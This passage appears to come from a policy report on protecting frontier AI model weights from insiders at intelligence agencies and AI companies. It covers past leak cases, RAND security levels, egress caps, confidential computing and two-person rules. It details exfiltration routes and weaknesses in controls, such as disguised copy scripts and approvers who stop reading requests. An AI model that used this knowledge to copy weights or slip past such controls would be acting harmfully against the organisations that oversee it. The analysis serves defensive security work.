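Agencies also depend on the people who work for their AI suppliers. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October, and the company fired him. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept private conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

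The conference room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder. The complaint says Alfozan was not authorized to use the room, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him near it several times. Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says captured him entering and checking behind the television. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* (2026) reports that the company found the recorder during a security sweep, about two days after prosecutors think he planted it.

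A microphone can pick up know-how and talk about an agency's business, though not model weights. Prosecutors say OpenAI executives met government officials in that room around the time the microphone was installed, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The prosecutors did not name the officials or their agencies. An intelligence agency can sweep its own meeting rooms for bugs, but at a supplier's office it mostly has to trust the supplier to do so.

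The charge against Alfozan is narrower than the espionage that early official statements suggested. Prosecutors later told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge, Alex Tse, said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered his release on a $1 million bond. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* (2026) reports all of this, and also that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and that his trial is set for 20 January 2027, a date his lawyers want to postpone. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

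On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his extensive contacts with Saudi officials. He was free on bond on 3 December 2026, when KQED published *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, and a hearing on the request was due that day.

### The failures compared

The table puts the six cases side by side. The OpenAI row describes allegations.

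| Case | Access | What the person took | Time unnoticed | How it came to light | Control missing or ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snowden, NSA | Contractor, mostly as system administrator | Up to 1.5 million documents | About a year | Newspapers published documents | No alerts for large downloads at his site |
| Schulte, CIA (Vault 7) | Developer with administrator rights | 180 GB to 34 TB, including hacking tools | About a year | WikiLeaks published | No user monitoring or server audit; shared passwords |
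| Teixeira, Air National Guard | IT support | Hundreds of photographed pages, and typed extracts | Over a year | Documents spread online | Supervisors did not fully report what they saw |
| Laatsch, DIA | IT specialist | Handwritten notes from secret and top secret material | FBI had a tip before the first known handover | Tip to the FBI | None publicly identified |
| Williams, Trenchant | General manager, reportedly with full network access | At least eight components of hacking tools | Up to three years | Reportedly, a product turned up with a broker | Reportedly, no independent check on his access |
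| OpenAI | Engineer with no authority to use the room | Recordings of meetings | About two days for the recorder that the company found | Security sweep | No camera in the room |

Privileged users did the most damage. Snowden and Schulte had administrator powers, and Williams reportedly did too. These three took the largest collections or the most dangerous material. Teixeira and Laatsch also had IT jobs, but as far as the public record shows, they read only what their ordinary accounts could open. Because very few people can reach model weights, the first three cases are a reasonable guide to weight theft, while the other two are a better guide to misuse.

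Insiders without IT jobs have also taken secrets. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, pleaded guilty to transmitting top secret information that appeared on social media in October 2024, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information* (2025).

Colleagues or managers had clearly seen warning signs in two cases, Teixeira's and Schulte's. Teixeira's supervisors had watched him break the rules for handling classified material. Snowden's case is debatable. The House committee pointed out that he was reprimanded after a quarrel with managers shortly before he began copying in bulk, but many employees quarrel with managers and steal nothing. Trenchant knew about a leak but suspected the wrong man. No warning signs about Laatsch have become public.

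The monitoring failures in these cases were of different kinds. Only Teixeira's case closely fits the pattern of an agency keeping a log that nobody read. The NSA had partial records of what Snowden opened, and the CIA's development network lacked the records it needed. At Trenchant, Williams himself may well have been reading the logs. Fixing only one of these failures would have stopped perhaps one or two of these people.

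The most consistent pattern is that, as far as outsiders can tell, none of the five employers discovered its theft through its own monitoring. Three found out when the stolen material was published, one case began with a tip, and one apparently began when stolen goods turned up elsewhere. OpenAI did find the recorder itself, by searching a room. Late discovery would be particularly damaging with a frontier model, because a stolen model is worth most in its first year or so, which is about how long Snowden and Schulte went unnoticed.

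### Thefts that nobody has detected

These are only the cases that were detected and then made public, and both steps skew the sample. It probably overrepresents leakers relative to spies, because insiders who publish what they take are almost certain to be found out, while an insider who works quietly for a competent foreign service may never be. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official, spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years, and the FBI identified him only after it bought material from a Russian source.

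The public record would also miss most of monitoring's successes, because an agency may remove someone's access and never mention it. The finding that monitoring caught none of the five is therefore weaker than it sounds. The cases also can't show how much any one missing control mattered. The CIA task force wrote that other systems lacked proper security too, and there is no public evidence that insiders stole from all of them.

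Even detected cases become public partly by luck. The CIA wrote its Vault 7 report for internal use, but outsiders can read parts of it because prosecutors introduced an excerpt as evidence in court and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained it (*Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, 2020).

No intelligence agency insider is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has, because agencies have been publicly known to run such models only since 2024, a foreign service that obtained one would want to keep it secret, and no published rule requires an agency to announce the loss.

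## What makes a model hard to copy?

Snowden and Schulte both had accounts that could read far more than their work required, and neither faced an effective limit on how much he could copy. An agency can protect a frontier model better, because almost nobody who uses the model needs to read its weights. The weights are also so large that moving them takes either a long time or a physical drive. Most technical barriers rely on one of these two facts.

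### RAND's security levels

The usual terms for these barriers come from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They identified 38 attack vectors, which are routes by which somebody could reach the weights, such as bribing an employee. The vectors fall into nine categories, from everyday social engineering to a military takeover. The researchers also estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each vector. For example, they put an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model at less than 20 percent, and the most capable state's at more than 80 percent.

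The five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main requirements that affect insiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Log access to the weights, and give it only to relevant groups of staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Keep the weights on servers and off laptops; prevent copies that break the security rules, or search for them regularly |
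| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Stop even authorised users from reading the weights directly, with rare exceptions; run an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Cap outgoing data in hardware; ban phones and drives near the weights; monitor staff who have direct access |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network completely; supervise everyone who enters |

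SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only SL2. However, RAND's example of an SL3 insider is a disgruntled employee. An insider working for a capable foreign service can draw on that service's planning and tools, and presumably belongs with the state attackers at SL4 and SL5. Intelligence agencies have to expect such insiders, so SL3 is a weak standard for them.

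RAND offered the levels as rough benchmarks, not a standard. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about basic points at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others thought no system could do much to hinder the most capable states. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since turned SL3 into 262 specific controls, which RAND says an organisation can put in place within six to 12 months.

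### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

A model usually exists in several copies. Engineers keep backups, older versions and test copies, and every data centre that serves users needs its own. RAND points out that an organisation can guard its main copy very well and still lose the weights through a forgotten one. RAND's first recommendations therefore include gathering the copies onto a few monitored systems.

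At SL2, researchers may make untracked copies of the weights on other servers inside the organisation, but every copy has to meet the same security requirements. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy. RAND also suggests that at this level no more than 20 people should be able to make copies, no more than 50 should be able to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 100 should be able to run their own code on the weights with capped output. Some of the experts thought these numbers were too high and that at most a few dozen people should have any access, while others saw no need for such cuts.

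Keeping fewer copies of the weights stops an engineer who doesn't need them from coming across them on a shared server, but it doesn't stop the 20 people who can still make copies. It also conflicts with NSPM-11's plans to share models across separate secure networks.

An analyst only needs to send and receive text, so the software between the analyst and the model doesn't need a function that returns the weights. Researchers who fine-tune the model need somewhat more access, and RAND suggests giving them two narrow functions. One runs data through the model and returns the results of its last layer, and the other carries the training signal back through the model. Neither gives direct access to the weights, but security staff still have to check how much each function could reveal, both in a single use and over many uses.

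Some work can't be done through a narrow interface, because popular tools for debugging a model or studying what happens inside it read all of the weights. For this work, RAND proposes an isolated room where the computers have no network connection or working ports and nobody may bring electronic devices in or out.

A narrow interface stops ordinary users and most contractors and developers from copying the model. It is weaker against the engineers who maintain the interface, because they can change what it returns. To address this, RAND's SL3 requires a second person to approve changes to sensitive code. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, so that other people have time to notice it. An interface also does very little to prevent misuse, because an analyst can look up a former partner while using it exactly as designed.

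### Encryption and confidential computing

Encrypted weights are useless without the key, so an organisation can protect them by keeping the key in a separate system that releases it only to approved machines. Before releasing the key, the system verifies the machine through a process called remote attestation. A chip in the machine measures the software as it starts up and signs the result with a secret that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The key system checks the signature, compares the measurements with an approved list, and sends the key if they match.

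Encrypting the weights so that only approved machines can decrypt them protects the weights from anyone who takes a disk or copies the encrypted file, which could include a data-centre technician, a cloud company employee or the person who runs the backups. It does not stop an administrator who controls an approved machine, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Anyone who can edit the list of approved machines also has to be trustworthy.

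Confidential computing prevents the approved machine's administrators from reading the weights. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents neither the administrators nor the operating system can read. RAND sets three conditions for using the technique to protect weights. The protected area must resist physical attack. The decryption key must be generated inside the area and never leave it. The area must also run only code that people have audited and signed beforehand, and that code must be able to output only the model's answers.

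The third condition matters a great deal for insiders, because if the approved code can output the weights, they can be copied even if administrators can't look inside. Confidential computing therefore takes power away from the people who run the machines and leaves it with those who write, audit and sign the code. This is usually an improvement because an organisation can review code before it runs, but the people who control the code also need to be monitored.

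RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was important, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production use on the chips that run AI models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes some gaps that remained in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking depend on the server's main processor, though ideally the AI chip would enforce both itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. A well-configured system may therefore keep out an administrator who logs in remotely, but there is less reason to trust it against a technician who has time alone with the hardware.

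Operations that are each harmless and individually approved by the organisation may also leak data when they run in combination. Thiergart and colleagues found no mechanism in current products to prevent this. They suggest that the chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does. Alternatively, engineers could bundle the operations into larger units and verify each unit as a whole. Security features take years to design into a chip, so an agency that wants them has to press manufacturers for them well before it buys.

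### Secure modules for weights

Organisations that issue the internet's security certificates keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. RAND proposes a similar device for AI models, which would hold the weights, answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning. Its hardware would give it no way to output the weights, and a tamper-proof enclosure would protect it from physical attack.

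Such a module would be the strongest barrier against privileged users, because even a group of administrators acting together could use the model only in the ways its designers had allowed. But building one is much harder than building a module for keys, because a key is tiny, while a frontier model takes up terabytes and needs many powerful chips to run at a useful speed. The module also wouldn't protect copies outside it, such as those the developer keeps for training the next version.

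For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. The participants ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. The module was still a proposal, since its entry is about designing and building one. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could gain from its recommendations, but mostly from those on security testing and the oversight of AI agents, so they have a less direct interest in these two rankings.

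### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. How well it protects a model depends on the model's size. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has one terabyte of weights, or eight trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, transferring the weights would take about 2.2 hours. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, it would take about 93 days.

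The real margin is probably smaller, because engineers can often store each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, and still have a model that works fairly well. Part of a model may also be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises organisations to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. The last column of the table applies this advice to the one-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to move 1 terabyte | Time to move 100 gigabytes |
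| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 50 gigabytes per month (RAND, SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights per year (RAND's example, SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights per year (RAND's example, SL3) | 100 years | 10 years |

RAND's figure for SL5 looks looser than those for the lower levels, but it covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including discs and paper. Several people have to review and approve each transfer.

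A limit of one megabit per second gives defenders time to detect a theft, but this helps only if somebody monitors the network's traffic. Copying the whole model at that rate takes 93 days, during which an analyst could notice a steady stream of data going to an unusual place. Snowden and Schulte each went unnoticed for about a year, which would have been long enough to copy this model almost four times.

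A much lower limit can work even if nobody detects the theft, because the model would be out of date before the copy was complete. Thiergart and colleagues rely on this when they describe a hardware cap as a barrier that holds even if every other measure fails. They give no figure for the cap, saying that organisations should set it according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. They add that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. If much smaller models become dangerous if stolen, it may stop working.

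A privileged user can raise the limit if it exists only as a software setting, so RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4, for example through cables that can't carry more data. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab with lighter controls, including egress limits on employees' devices and a rule that those devices run only approved programs. The lab designed its security to resist only unsophisticated insiders.

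RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it. Which view is right probably depends on what the organisation does with the model. A connection of one megabit per second can carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text each second, so an agency whose analysts only read answers could work under quite a low cap. A company that trains one model across several data centres has to move very large amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules might make such training infeasible.

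### Removable drives and retired hardware

An egress limit applies only to data that crosses the network connection, so it doesn't stop somebody from carrying data out of the building on a drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes. The CIA's development network had no effective control over removable drives when Schulte stole its hacking tools, so a cap on network traffic alone might not have stopped him.

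The defences against someone carrying the weights out on a drive are mostly physical. At SL3, RAND recommends that organisations block unapproved devices from USB ports and search the premises for unauthorised equipment about once a month. At SL4, it recommends that they remove the ports or fill them with glue, and ban phones, laptops and storage devices from the area around the weights. For the most isolated networks, RAND also recommends that any authorised disc or drive hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, which is ten gigabytes for the one-terabyte model.

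These measures work well against visitors, cleaners and most technicians. They are weaker against people whose job includes carrying storage devices, and strict egress limits create more of this work, because the SL5 Standard requires data over the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. A courier who has the drive but no key can't read it, so an agency should give the drive and the key to different people.

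Old equipment needs the same attention as new drives. A server that has run a model may still have the weights on its disks when the agency replaces it, and the people who take it away may have no clearance. If the disks only ever held encrypted weights, destroying every copy of the key makes them unreadable. Otherwise the agency has to destroy the disks and check them against an inventory to make sure none is missing. Thiergart and colleagues mention disposal only briefly, as one stage of the hardware's life when tampering is possible. Agencies already have procedures for disposing of classified disks, and these should cover model weights as long as staff treat the weights as classified.

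### The SL5 Standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The first draft of the group's standard, version 0.1 (Thiergart et al., March 2026), contains 43 controls in ten families, all based on NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so meeting all 43 controls would not be enough to reach SL5.

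The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the outside world, although it can link several buildings through encrypted lines. The inner layer consists of "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can work directly with the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware caps its outgoing data. Every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave, so nobody may write and run code interactively inside one. This rule is meant to stop a talented insider with legitimate access from improvising code.

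The facility rules come largely from the standards for rooms where US agencies handle compartmented intelligence. All the network's equipment, including the terminals staff use to reach it, has to be in such a room. The rooms have solid walls, soundproofing, and shielding against the faint radio signals that computers emit. They have no wireless devices, microphones or cameras, and people enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. The racks that hold the weights need additional shielding.

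The workforce rules divide all jobs into five sensitivity levels. Employees at the lowest level sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept basic monitoring. Those at the third must report foreign contacts and face restrictions on second jobs, and those at the fourth must also give notice of travel. Custodians of the weights, who are at the fifth level, undergo the closest monitoring, repeat their background screening every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only they may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

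Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet and monitor its staff well enough alone. Private employers can't see the records that government investigators use, and some US states restrict how closely employers may monitor staff. The draft leaves open whether companies need the government's help with vetting, and whether a company's certification of its own secure rooms means much compared with government accreditation.

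An intelligence agency, by contrast, already has accredited rooms and government background investigations, but it may well lack weight enclaves, signed code and caps on outgoing data. Snowden and Schulte both held clearances, and background investigations did not prevent either theft. The parts of the standard specific to AI models are therefore probably the most useful to an agency.

### How secure the leading companies are

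On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

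The two accounts are broadly consistent, but a rating on this scale depends partly on the assessor's judgment. RAND did not design the levels for certification, so the assessor has to decide how much a missing measure matters. Anthropic's own statement is stronger evidence. Free Press Journal reports that the company acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

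SL3 is also the first level that deals with insiders, although coverage of the story concentrated on Chinese hackers. A company just below SL3 may lack some of RAND's basic protections against a disgruntled employee. This matters to intelligence agencies because the company that trained a model normally keeps the weights, so someone could steal the model from the company however well an agency guards its own copy. The exception is a version that the agency has fine-tuned itself and that exists nowhere else.

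Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) notes that such changes could slow development while the companies are racing each other. OpenAI responded that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Anthropic said that countering state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that the companies should have to do much more.

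### Know-how and imitation

These barriers don't stop people from leaving with what they know, and even a visitor can pick up a training technique by glancing at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for such insights and propose five security levels for them, modelled on the levels for weights. Their main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight, and a person who leaves or betrays the organisation can reveal less.

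Dividing knowledge slows research because researchers can't talk as freely. The lower security levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The highest could involve isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some of the measures might need government support. An agency that only runs a model has less of this know-how to protect, but its staff know which tasks the model performs, what data it can reach and where its protections are weak. The agency can limit how many of them know all three.

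Imitating a model by distillation requires only its answers, not its weights, so egress limits do little to prevent it. A billion words of plain text take up about six gigabytes, so a cap that would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model for a century could still let that much text out within a year. Confidential computing and secure modules don't help either, because both are designed to let answers out.

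The remaining defence is to limit how much each person can use the model. RAND suggests capping how fast each account can receive answers, for example at 100 tokens per second. An account could still collect more than six million words a day at that rate, so an agency could set a much lower limit for analysts who read the answers themselves. Automated tools are harder to limit because they may send thousands of legitimate queries an hour. RAND also recommends looking for unusual patterns across all accounts, in case someone spreads queries over several of them.

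RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) includes adding small random changes to the model's outputs, which make them less useful for training a copy. Analysts may object if this affects the wording of intelligence reports. RAND regards AI-specific measures like this as less reliable than most of its others.

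## How do clearances, compartments and two-person rules limit access?

A few people, such as the engineers who approve code and the custodians who make copies, must be able to get past even the best technical barriers around a model. Agencies choose these people, and limit what each can do alone, using procedures they developed for documents and ciphers long before they had AI models.

### How an agency grants and removes access

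Americans can apply for a clearance only if an agency or contractor sponsors them for a job that needs one. The candidate completes a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past jobs. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the candidate, and an official weighs the results against 13 published guidelines. The CIA and the NSA add a polygraph test. In Britain, people who need regular, unsupervised access to top secret material go through developed vetting, which includes a detailed interview about their finances and private lives.

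The US government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances only about every five years, so it could miss problems that arose in between. It has mostly replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking criminal, financial and other records and alert an investigator to, say, an arrest or a sudden large debt. Agencies therefore learn sooner about problems that appear in those records. Quarrels at work usually don't appear there, though, and both Snowden and Schulte had quarrelled with people at work before their thefts.

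Whoever holds an ordinary classified file usually decides, often informally, whether a cleared person needs to know what it contains. Compartments have a stricter process, in which a manager nominates the person and explains why the job requires access, and the official responsible for the compartment approves or refuses. Once approved, the person attends a briefing, signs a further nondisclosure agreement and joins the compartment's access list.

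An administrator then carries out the decision by setting an account's permissions, which may allow more than the job requires, as Teixeira's did. Similarly, an engineer who only needs to restart a model's servers might also have permission to read the disks that hold its weights.

When someone leaves the agency, security staff debrief them and administrators close their accounts. Moves within an agency are harder to handle, because the person keeps the clearance and may still help old colleagues, so nobody has a strong reason to close the old accounts. Hurel and colleagues call the general problem "access persistence" and recommend credentials that expire automatically. This is a good rule for model access because an account closes even if everyone forgets about it.

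The agency also has to know who its users are and which groups they belong to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid the difficulties of complying. An intelligence agency whose records listed only account names could face a similar choice if it had to remove one contractor's staff overnight.

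### Grades of access to a model

Access to a model should have more than one level, because an analyst who asks it questions and a custodian who copies it pose very different risks. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels for outside evaluators. The first allows a person only to send queries and read the answers. The second adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it, and the third gives full access to the weights.

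The researchers also rated how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. For theft of the model, they rated reading its internals as high, and querying it, changing its internals and controlling the computing infrastructure as medium. Across all the risks, they considered the ability to change the model the most dangerous. They describe the ratings, which come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, as indicative. Google supported the project. The project excluded access by government regulators and police, so applying its findings to an agency's own staff takes some adaptation.

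The medium rating for infrastructure looks too low for an agency that runs its own servers without confidential computing, because its administrators can usually copy the decrypted weights. The three levels also don't include a separate one for people who query a model with its safeguards off. These people see no more of the model's internals than other users, but they can get help with tasks that the model would otherwise refuse. The table lists five grades that an agency could use instead.

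| Grade | Who needs it | Reasonable conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query the model | Analysts | A clearance, and a need to know for the data that the system can search |
| Query it with safeguards off | Testers and some cyber operators | A named list, a stated purpose and an expiry date |
| Fine-tune it | A small engineering team | A second person reviews the training data and the finished model |
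| Administer it | System administrators | Two people for any change that could expose the weights; no say over their own permissions |
| Move its weights | A handful of custodians | Two people from different parts of the agency, who approve each copy separately |

Holding one of these grades should not automatically give someone the grades below it. A custodian who moves encrypted weights between machines does not need to search intercepted messages, and an administrator can usually keep the system running without reading analysts' questions. If senior technical staff receive every lower grade by default, they can both misuse the model and copy it.

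RUSI's article acknowledges reasonable arguments for tiered access, which could include giving vetted experts versions with and without guardrails. Its main concern is who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. The article is about companies and governments, but the same questions matter inside an agency. Written criteria make it harder for a manager to give a favoured colleague the unrestricted version, and a right of appeal gives analysts an alternative to borrowing someone else's login.

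### The two-person rule for weapons and keys

The most dangerous grades of access need a control that still works when vetting has failed. Under the US military's two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or certain of its components. The Defense Department's definition also requires each of them to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task, so a guard who watches a technician without understanding the work doesn't count as the second person.

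Under a related rule, two officers launching a land-based missile must turn their keys at the same time, using switches too far apart for one person to reach both, and a second crew in another control centre normally has to do the same. The hardware enforces this rule whether or not the officers are willing to follow it.

US agencies apply a similar rule, two-person integrity, to storing and handling certain cryptographic keys. The official glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems requires two authorised people who can each recognise a wrong step. It also defines a "no-lone zone", a space that must be either empty or occupied by at least two cleared people within sight of each other. As with model weights, someone can copy a key and leave the original in place. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold cipher keys and other secrets to the Soviet Union for about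 17 years, and the Navy could not tell from its own stock of keys that copies existed.

For a model, the nearest equivalent is to require two people to approve any export of the weights, with software or hardware that blocks the export until both have approved. The second person needs to read the command and understand what it will do, which is harder than watching someone remove a part from a bomb. A short script can copy a file under a misleading name, and an approver who sees only a ticket labeled "routine backup" cannot detect this.

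### How much a second person helps

Suppose 50 people can each copy a model alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of deciding to steal it. Detected betrayal among clearance holders is much rarer than this assumed rate. The United States has roughly four million clearance holders and prosecutes only a handful of them for espionage in a typical year. However, people who can copy a frontier model would attract unusual interest from foreign intelligence services.

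The chance that all 50 stay honest for a year is 0.999 to the 50th power, or about 95.1 percent. That leaves about a 4.9 percent chance that at least one does not, which would mean a theft roughly every 20 years.

If a theft requires two people and any two of the 50 will do, there are 1,225 possible pairs. If each person decides independently, the chance that both members of a given pair decide to steal in the same year is one in a million. The chance of at least one such pair is about 0.12 percent, roughly 40 times lower than the risk from a lone thief.

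With 10 people, the chance that at least one turns is about 1 percent. There are only 45 possible pairs, so the chance that two do is about 0.0045 percent. Shortening the list from 50 to 10 cuts the chance of a lone theft by a factor of five and the chance of a theft by a pair by a factor of about 27, because the number of pairs falls faster than the number of people. A two-person rule is therefore a reason to keep the list short, although managers may be tempted to let the list grow once the rule is in place.

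These results depend heavily on the custodians acting independently. Suppose both answer to the same superior, whose orders they always obey and who also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning. The superior alone then adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, however short the list is. With 10 people on the list, requiring a second person now cuts the risk about tenfold instead of more than 200-fold.

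Habit can do more damage, because most requests are legitimate and a custodian who has approved several hundred in a row may stop reading them. The table adds these cases to the earlier figures, using the same assumed 1 in 1,000 chance.

| Assumption | Yearly risk with 50 people | Yearly risk with 10 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person can copy the model alone | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Two must collude, and their choices are independent | 0.12% | 0.0045% |
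| As above, but one superior can order any two to do it | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| Two approvals, but the second person passes one bad request in ten unread | 0.6% | 0.10% |
| Two approvals, but the second person passes everything | 4.9% | 1.0% |

The fourth row is optimistic because it assumes each thief tries only once. Someone who can keep asking different colleagues will probably find one who approves the request without reading it, so a refusal should block the request everywhere and alert security staff. The agency can also submit occasional fake requests to see who approves them.

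Choosing the two people from separate chains of command prevents a shared superior from ordering both to approve, provided each has a real right to refuse. Shared passwords, like those on the CIA's development network, would still defeat this arrangement because one person could supply both approvals.

### The NSA's reforms after 2013

The NSA had to apply these ideas quickly to thousands of computers after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Its director, Keith Alexander, then told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. That August he said it would also cut about 90 percent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators, mainly through automation.

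Congress later ordered an audit, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret until 2017, when the department released a redacted version in response to a freedom of information request, according to GovExec (2017).

The NSA started 40 security measures in June 2013, and its director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees it had completed 34. The auditors chose the seven of the 40 that they thought mattered most for insider risk and visited four sites in 2016. They found that the NSA had carried out two, partly carried out two more, and failed to carry out the other three effectively.

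The two-person rule was one of the measures that partly succeeded. The version that the auditors examined applied to data centres and machine rooms, so it controlled who could be near the equipment. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Two people could have entered a room together, as the rule required, and one could still have opened a rack unrelated to their task.

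A rule about rooms also doesn't stop an administrator who types commands from a desk elsewhere, which is how an insider would most likely copy a model's weights. One of the other 33 measures may have covered commands, but their descriptions are hidden in the released text.

The agency had also begun to require two-stage authentication, a second proof of identity at login, but not for all high-risk users. That gap also weakens a two-person rule, because someone who needs a second approval can more easily use a colleague's stolen password to supply it.

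Before the reforms, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In the summer of 2013 the agency withdrew privileges from only some of these users and made them reapply with a justification. It then reported that it had reduced the total, but the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that it had only established a starting point, and that the number of privileged users rose steadily from there. The figures are redacted.

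FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA had cut the number of its system administrators. The number of privileged users could still have risen, since not every privileged user is a system administrator. But officials never gave the auditors documents showing the number of privileged users before and after the cut, so nobody outside the agency could check how large it was.

The same thing happened with data transfer agents, the people the NSA authorises to move files on removable media. The agency's list of them had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. In early 2014 it made everyone reapply. It then declared a reduction by comparing the number of requests with an earlier estimate that it couldn't support. The number of agents grew over the next 12 months. At an agency with its own copy of a frontier model, data transfer agents could carry the weights out on a drive.

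The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but objected to some of the criticism. It told the auditors that it had acted urgently after an unforeseen breach, that nobody can eliminate insider risk, and that its progress was "a good news story". The first two points are fair. The auditors replied that a plan with measurable goals would have shown whether the measures worked, and that in some cases the NSA had written up its actions only after reporting a measure as complete.

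This happened ten years ago, and the NSA may have fixed every problem since, but the audit is still a useful guide to what tends to go wrong. The NSA was well resourced, under pressure from Congress and responding to the largest leak in its history, yet three years after announcing a two-person rule it had applied the rule only partly. An agency that holds a model's weights should be able to say on any given day how many people can copy them, which the NSA could not have said about the data on its own network in 2013.

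### A model that combines what people may not

The need-to-know rule works partly because searching is slow. An analyst may have access to thousands of files but will open only a few. An AI system can search all of them in seconds and summarise what they have in common.

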